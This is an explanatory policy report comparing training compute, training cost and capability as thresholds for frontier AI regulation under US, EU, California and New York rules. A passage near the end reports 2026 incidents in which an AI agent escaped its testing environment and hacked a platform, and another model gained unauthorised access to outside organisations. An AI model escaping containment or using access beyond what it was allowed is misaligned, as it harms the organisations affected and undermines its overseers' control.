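# Choosing the metric for frontier AI regulatory thresholds: training FLOP, training cost or capability

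## What is a threshold for, and what could it measure?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind the leading chatbots, that ranks among the most capable of its time. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and some US states have written, or tried to write, rules for these models. These rules typically require developers to notify the authorities, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Such rules need a threshold, a value of some measured quantity above which the duties begin. Lawmakers have tried basing thresholds on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, the cost of that training, the developer's revenue, and what the finished model can do in tests. The choice is awkward because the easily measured quantities are rarely what lawmakers worry about.

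Thresholds are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives examples from other fields. The Federal Reserve scrutinises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, and federal labour law exempts small businesses from record-keeping if their revenue is below $500,000. Risk mostly rises gradually, so any single cutoff produces some error. A bank just under $250 billion, for example, is hardly safer than one just over it.

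### Why draw a line at all

The case for treating frontier models separately goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without anyone expecting or noticing them, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and models can spread quickly beyond their developer's control. One danger it describes is a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon. Very little of this applies to a program that only composes music, and duties designed for frontier models would be a heavy and mostly pointless burden on its developer.

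Developers also have to be able to tell which side of the threshold they are on. When they can't, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* from the Institute for Law & AI, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, others unintentionally do too little and face penalties, and the public pays for extra litigation and gets less protection.

A threshold can cover too many models or too few. If it covers models that pose little risk, startups and academic groups spend money on compliance, and regulators spend scarce staff time reading the results. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns of this strain if a fixed threshold covers more models each year. US export controls on supercomputers ran into the problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its processing speed, commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration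 had to keep raising the figure to avoid hurting the American computer industry.

Under-inclusion means failing to cover models that pose high risk. Its harm is harder to see because it appears only when something goes wrong. Anderljung and colleagues would confine regulation to harms so serious that remedies after the fact are not enough. They accept that any workable definition will probably cover too many models. They therefore propose a clear exemption at the bottom, for example for every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so that small developers know the rules don't apply to them.

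The drafting of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to guard against both errors. The May 2024 version had a clause to catch highly capable models that used little computation. The final version dropped that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have exempted models that used a lot of computation but cost less than that to train.

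### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

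Hardly anyone needs to count the steps one by one. The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. In training, a second pass then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

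training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). About 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed would take a week to do that much computation. The model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the same formula, such a dataset would hold about 17 trillion tokens, close to the size of Meta's.

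The formula is an approximation that ignores, for example, the extra computation needed for long stretches of text. A bigger gap for a law is that the formula covers pre-training, the first big run on text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore the fine-tuning that follows pre-training because it usually added around 1% to total training compute, but the EU's rules count it.

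Inference compute is the FLOP a finished model uses when it answers or acts. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B. The model would have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times the text it trained on, before its inference compute matched its training compute. Inference compute is therefore small for a single answer but large for a popular service. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute-threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

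### Why compute has stood in for capability

Capability means what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make a pathogen. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and much of the appeal of training compute is that it has tended to rise and fall with capability.

The regularity is clearest for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law as compute grows, if the developer uses the compute well, and their trends held over many orders of magnitude. With their exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Performance on practical tasks usually improves as loss falls, but less smoothly. Heim and Koessler point out that abilities can seem to appear suddenly while loss declines steadily, and that on a few tasks performance got worse for a while as models grew.

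Meta's models show the pattern on a small scale. The scores below are from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The estimates for the two smaller models assume they trained on the same roughly 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 |

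These three models share a developer and a recipe. The relationship between compute and performance is less consistent across the whole industry. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With developer and release period held constant, ten times more compute was associated with a gain equivalent to going from 50% to about 69% on MMLU-Pro. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance for the very best models, but explained only 32% of the differences across all 809. Two models from the same firm could differ more than fortyfold in compute efficiency.

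A very high FLOP count is therefore good evidence that a model ranks near the top, but a model's rank is much less certain when its count is middling. MMLU-Pro is also an exam, and doing well on it is quite different from being able to help with a weapon. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with the same 6-times formula, so their result concerns pre-training and provides little evidence about gains that come later.

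### A filter, a trigger and a standard

Compute is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A very capable model may do little damage if few people want to misuse it or if society is well prepared. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a different role for each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds first pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Under capability thresholds, a developer has to add protections or hold a model back if tests find that it has a given dangerous ability. Both rest on risk thresholds, which state how much expected harm is too much.

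Other industries already use limits of this last kind. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of economic damage. Analysts would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that damage, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated increase would exceed the cap without safeguards.

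Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on a legal risk limit alone because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. There is little history to learn from, the technology has an enormous range of uses, and a company whose release depends on its own estimate has a reason to make the estimate low. They would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that capability thresholds can be stricter than necessary, because companies setting them have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and given less thought to how likely that is.

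Heim and Koessler generalize this reasoning to argue that a cruder proxy should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A compute threshold is suitable for requiring developers to notify a regulator or run tests, but not for requiring them to withhold a model. If tests show that a model is harmless, its developer should be able to drop precautions it took only because of the FLOP count.

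*The California Report* is more sceptical of training compute than Heim and Koessler, who call it the most suitable metric currently available for a first filter. The report advises against using compute alone and says it may work best as a first filter "if training compute thresholds are used at all". One of its objections is that training compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model. Both give compute the same role, and they disagree mostly about how well it works as a filter and for how long.

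A threshold used as a filter can miss dangerous models, and later tests cannot correct that mistake because a model below the threshold may never be tested. Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct, since the tests can show that it is harmless. This argues for setting the threshold fairly low and imposing only light duties on the models above it, or for giving the regulator another way to reach models that the filter missed.

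### What the line should follow

Lawmakers may want a line to follow any of three things, and they often do not say which.

One possible aim of a threshold is to capture every model above a fixed level of danger. A law with this aim should cover any model that could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen, regardless of who built it or when. If the threshold is set in FLOP, it has to fall as better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, and it can rise if society's defences improve.

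A threshold could also target the moving frontier, because nobody has had time to study the abilities of the newest models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this approach with US chemicals law, which requires a licence to manufacture any substance that is not already on the regulator's list. Models would leave the regulated group as officials came to understand them, and a FLOP threshold would rise with the largest training runs.

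A threshold may also be meant to pick out developers large enough to bear the duties. Compute does this fairly well because it costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices. As those prices fall, smaller firms can afford to train above the same FLOP threshold, so a lawmaker with this aim would raise it. However, a developer's size is a poor guide to danger. *The California Report* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model.

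No fixed threshold can satisfy all three aims for long. In 2024, all three supported covering Llama 3.1 405B. It was close to the best models of its day, it was capable enough to deserve testing, and at Heim and Koessler's rate the hardware rental alone would have cost about $27 million, which only a well-funded developer could afford. A new model trained with the same compute is behind the frontier and cheaper to make, so a law aimed at the frontier should exempt it, and a law meant to spare small developers might have to. But better methods have probably made it more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, so a law aimed at dangerous models should still cover it.

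*The California Report* recommends choosing a metric that fits the law's purpose. Under this approach, a law to protect small firms would use revenue or head count, one to prevent misuse would use test results, and one to guard against large-scale disruption would use the number of users. The metric must also work in practice, and three tests matter most in judging whether it will.

The metric should be measurable, so that two competent people who look at the same model get roughly the same number. It should also be knowable before training starts, because a duty to protect a model from theft during training is no use if the developer learns only afterwards that the duty applied. Developers can estimate training compute in advance because they plan such expensive runs carefully, whereas a capability test requires a model that is at least partly trained.

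The metric should also be hard to avoid. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can build a model that does badly on the test but keeps the ability. It helps if outsiders can check the figure. *The California Report* warns that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, very few may find that it does, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Heim and Koessler expect that these criteria will often conflict with accuracy, because the metrics that track risk most closely tend to be the hardest to measure.

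## How do the FLOP thresholds in EU and US law work?

The United States and the European Union both based their thresholds on training compute. A US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 set by the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The executive order lasted less than fifteen months, but state legislatures have since copied its threshold. The EU threshold is still in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the obligations attached to it.

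### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Its reporting rules were aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which are broad, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to design or acquire a biological weapon. The definition covered a model even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In notes on the order published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained that people can easily train such safeguards away, often for a few hundred dollars.

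This was a definition by capability, which is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting, and it supplied three numbers to use in the meantime:

- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins;
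- a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, meaning a set of closely networked machines in one data centre.

Companies training, or planning to train, a model above either of the first two thresholds had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order did not require companies to run red-team tests or hold a model back. Heim and Koessler argue that it still pushed companies to test, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

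Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster above the threshold had to report its location and computing power. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 320,000 A100 chips. A cluster of that size running at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Large training runs tend to achieve about 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The threshold let the government see who could train a very large model before training started. As Heim and Koessler note, it also covered hardware that might be used to run finished models.

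The biological threshold is the hardest of the three to defend. Specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a lower threshold makes sense. But the order set it a thousand times lower, and many more developers can afford training at that scale. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little research on whether their abilities rise predictably with compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology. When they wrote in 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model was above 10^23 FLOP.

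### Why 10^26, and which model crossed it first

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same figure as an example in their 2023 paper, but it is not publicly known whether the White House took it from there.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, puts GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The order's threshold was about five times that. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it as of July 2024. They read it as a threshold for future models, which are the most likely to have new abilities. They think a regulator should choose such a threshold only if it believes that no existing model is a concern, even after post-training.

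President Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of AI* on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes it the first model known to have crossed the order's threshold.

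As far as public estimates show, no company released a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. But the reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so a company preparing a run of that size in 2024 already had to report it.

### How 10^26 outlived the order

Before the order was revoked, California legislators had already used its threshold in SB 1047, together with a minimum training cost. The governor vetoed that bill, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as in the order. Developers of such models must publish information about each new one and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

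SB 53 also specifies which computation counts toward the threshold, which the order did not. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Today's reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, so excluding it could have put some of them below the threshold.

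New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also combined a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a training-cost test. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps the FLOP threshold but replaces the cost test with California's revenue condition. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, use 10^26 too.

Copying the threshold lets a developer calculate one total and know where it stands in several states. But the threshold no longer gives the government early notice of the next generation of models, as it did in 2023, when it was higher than the training compute of any known model. It now applies to products people already use, such as Grok 3, which had been on the market for almost a year when SB 53 took effect.

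### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name is a provider, wherever it is based. Every provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have to do considerably more.

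A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This comparison would be difficult to apply without a number. Article 51 sets one by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption stands until someone disproves it, so a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

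The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act "initially" set the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU with an officially reported total above 10^25, Inflection-2, and a few more that outsiders had estimated to be above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The EU threshold was therefore aimed at the most advanced existing models, while the US order's higher threshold was aimed at their successors. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it would take about twenty months to go from the EU threshold to the US one.

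The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the threshold works. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and the method used to estimate it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout development, because later training could push it over the threshold.

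Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. If the model is openly released, the provider also loses an exemption from some documentation duties. A provider that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the Commission can classify its model anyway. Most of these duties suit a threshold used as a first filter, because they make the provider examine the model more closely. Heim and Koessler thought that the duties to reduce risks and secure the model might go further than a FLOP count can justify. They wanted the codes of practice, which spell out the duties in detail, to base the required safeguards on test results.

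The European Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably is if its training took more than that and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure after a public consultation. It had first included smaller models among its reference models, but decided they were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

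Under the guidelines, whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do as well as on its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the 10^23 threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose, because transcription is all it does well. A chess program trained with the same compute neither produces text nor performs a wide range of tasks. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

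### What counts towards the total

The Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the guidelines, the provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that changes the parameters. A company that merges the parameters of existing models adds up the compute that went into each.

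The compute count also includes generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes compute used to generate data the provider later discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to select from.

The guidelines leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including red-teaming;
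- research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them;
- the training of a stronger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation);
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that a developer does only to save memory.

These choices can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler recommended, the same model would be 20% below the threshold. The exclusions matter just as much, because a small model distilled from a very large one might stay well under 10^25 even though its abilities derive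 from a training run far above it.

Their argument that fine-tuning adds very little compute is weaker now. In 2024, the most fine-tuning compute they knew of for a language model was about 14% of its pre-training compute, and developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning. They had two other reasons for not counting it. The research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be burdensome. But even then they accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

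Providers may work out the total in either of two ways. One uses the model's design, as in the 6-times formula, and the other uses the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Training on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 30 days at 40% of that speed, takes about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just enough to cross the EU's threshold. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, but an operation counts the same at any precision.

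Under the guidelines, a provider's estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This margin is fairly large for a legal threshold but small compared with the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. It matters most for companies that aim to stay just below the threshold.

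### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and treating each of them as a provider would overwhelm the regulator. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model therefore becomes the modified model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few modifications are close to that large, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

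The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated identical modifications differently depending on the size of the original. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

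This fallback gives odd results for the largest models. A company that knows the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train can use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, but a company that doesn't know the original figure becomes a provider at a hundredth of that amount. The rule is also based on the assumption that modifications become more dangerous as they use more compute. Yet the safeguards that Scharre described can be removed from an openly released model for a few hundred dollars, with compute far below the one-third threshold.

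If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, a company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new data. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

### The number in 2026, and the first enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 10^23 FLOP as the current value of the separate threshold for general-purpose models.

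An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the European Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to anything.

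So the Commission began enforcing the rules with the original FLOP threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

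The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about the duties that apply only to them. The FLOP count therefore already affects which questions a company has to answer.

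The Office soon had more specific questions to ask after the summer's incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

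In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Commission has also been criticised for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

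The table compares the main thresholds as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Number | What counts | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, general models | More than 10^26 operations | Computing power used in training, not defined further | Report on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, biological models | More than 10^23 operations | The same, if the data are mainly biological sequences | The same | Revoked January 2025 |
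| US order, clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s | Theoretical capacity of one networked cluster | Report location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP | Compute that directly changes the parameters | Indicates that the basic duties apply | Non-binding guideline, in use |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | All compute that adds to capabilities, with listed exceptions | Presumption of systemic risk; notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
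| EU, modified models | More than a third of the original's compute | Compute used for the modification | Modifier becomes a provider | Non-binding guideline, in use |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish information and report incidents; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
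| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Follows California's definition | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU and California thresholds differ tenfold, and the two laws also count compute differently. Unlike California's law, the EU's rules explicitly count the compute used to generate synthetic data and include a one-third rule for modified models. A developer near either threshold therefore can't assume that its total under one law also applies under the other.

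### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

The most thorough defence of thresholds like these is Heim and Koessler's paper. They start from the premise that a first filter must sort a very large number of models cheaply and early. EU law already has such filters. For example, the Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, without anyone first having to show that the platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler rate possible AI metrics by how well they would work as a first filter, and some of their ratings are below.

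| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to avoid | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
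| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute is the most practical metric for a threshold because every metric that tracks risk better is either unavailable before training or very hard to measure. One example is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. It would address one of the main weaknesses of a fixed FLOP threshold, but researchers disagree on which measure of performance to adjust by, and a developer can only know the result after training. Heim and Koessler call it promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

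Parameter count is as easy to measure as compute but is a worse guide to capability. Some designs add many parameters without making the model much more capable, and developers can remove parameters from a finished model without losing much capability. Compute also reflects the amount of training data, which parameter count leaves out.

Most developers train on rented chips or in large data centres, so the company that runs the hardware can confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. An outside party would need much more access to check a test result, and might have to run the test again.

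The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they call a first pass. A reader who gave more weight to how well each metric tracks risk would rank the metrics differently.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk, and they would keep it out of most AI law. Copyright and privacy problems arise with small models too, and discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, so rules on these matters should apply regardless of FLOP.

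Heim and Koessler also accept that the relationship between compute and capability is based on past observations and could weaken if developers moved away from today's methods or if pre-training came to matter less. Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 paper that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. A threshold used as a filter can work even if compute is only loosely connected with risk, as long as regulators keep adjusting it and later tests determine which safeguards a model needs.

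Dangerous models that fall below the threshold would still escape the tests. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. Much of their case for compute depends on their predictions that such improvements would not let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and capability would be gradual enough for regulators to respond.

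## How did the training-cost triggers work, and why did company revenue replace them?

A FLOP count shows how much computation went into a model, but not whether its developer can afford lawyers and safety testers. To address this, legislators in California and New York added a cost condition. Both states' bills imposed duties on a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computation cost more than $100 million. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, SB 1047, and in March 2026 New York replaced the cost condition in its RAISE Act with the revenue test from California's SB 53.

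### The two conditions in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced the cost condition at a town hall, where he said "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A representative of one of the bill's sponsors added that the target was a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

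The $100 million condition changed nothing at first by Wiener's own figures, since a press release on the California State Senate website put the cost of any system at the 10^26 FLOP threshold above that amount. It would matter in later years, as computation got cheaper. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) traces the condition to a common criticism of the bill, that a FLOP threshold alone would eventually cover far more than frontier models. The condition also had a political use. *SB 1047 is weakened*, a LessWrong post about the change, argued that nobody spending over $100 million on computation could plausibly claim to be the little guy.

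The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to make a reasonable estimate of the cost of the computation, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began. Spending on anything else, such as salaries or data, did not count toward the threshold. Companies that owned their chips or had negotiated a discount had to use the same market rate. Later changes in the market could not move a model across the threshold.

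The bill had a lower pair of thresholds for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computation cost more than $10 million. Wiener added the $10 million figure in August 2024. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, it was meant to protect people who build on openly released models, and no agency could have changed it.

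These figures left fine-tuners with no duties for a large range of modifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's June version, doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every copy that others fine-tuned below the threshold. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications suggested that it had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

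The August change may have widened the gap. The original developer's duties extended to modified copies that met the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative". In the final text, a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations met that definition only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded copies whose safeguards had been removed by cheap fine-tuning, although this may have been a drafting error.

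From 2026, the dollar thresholds would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures. The Assembly committee offered this as reassurance to the industry. It also recognized that California would need a new law to cover 10^26 FLOP models if training one came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of causing catastrophic harm.

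### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so converting FLOP to dollars takes two steps:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price of one chip

The NVIDIA H100, a standard chip for large training runs when California debated the bill, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If a developer achieves 40% of that, each chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. The table repeats the calculation at other prices.

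| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | Condition that decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | Both at once |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Cost |

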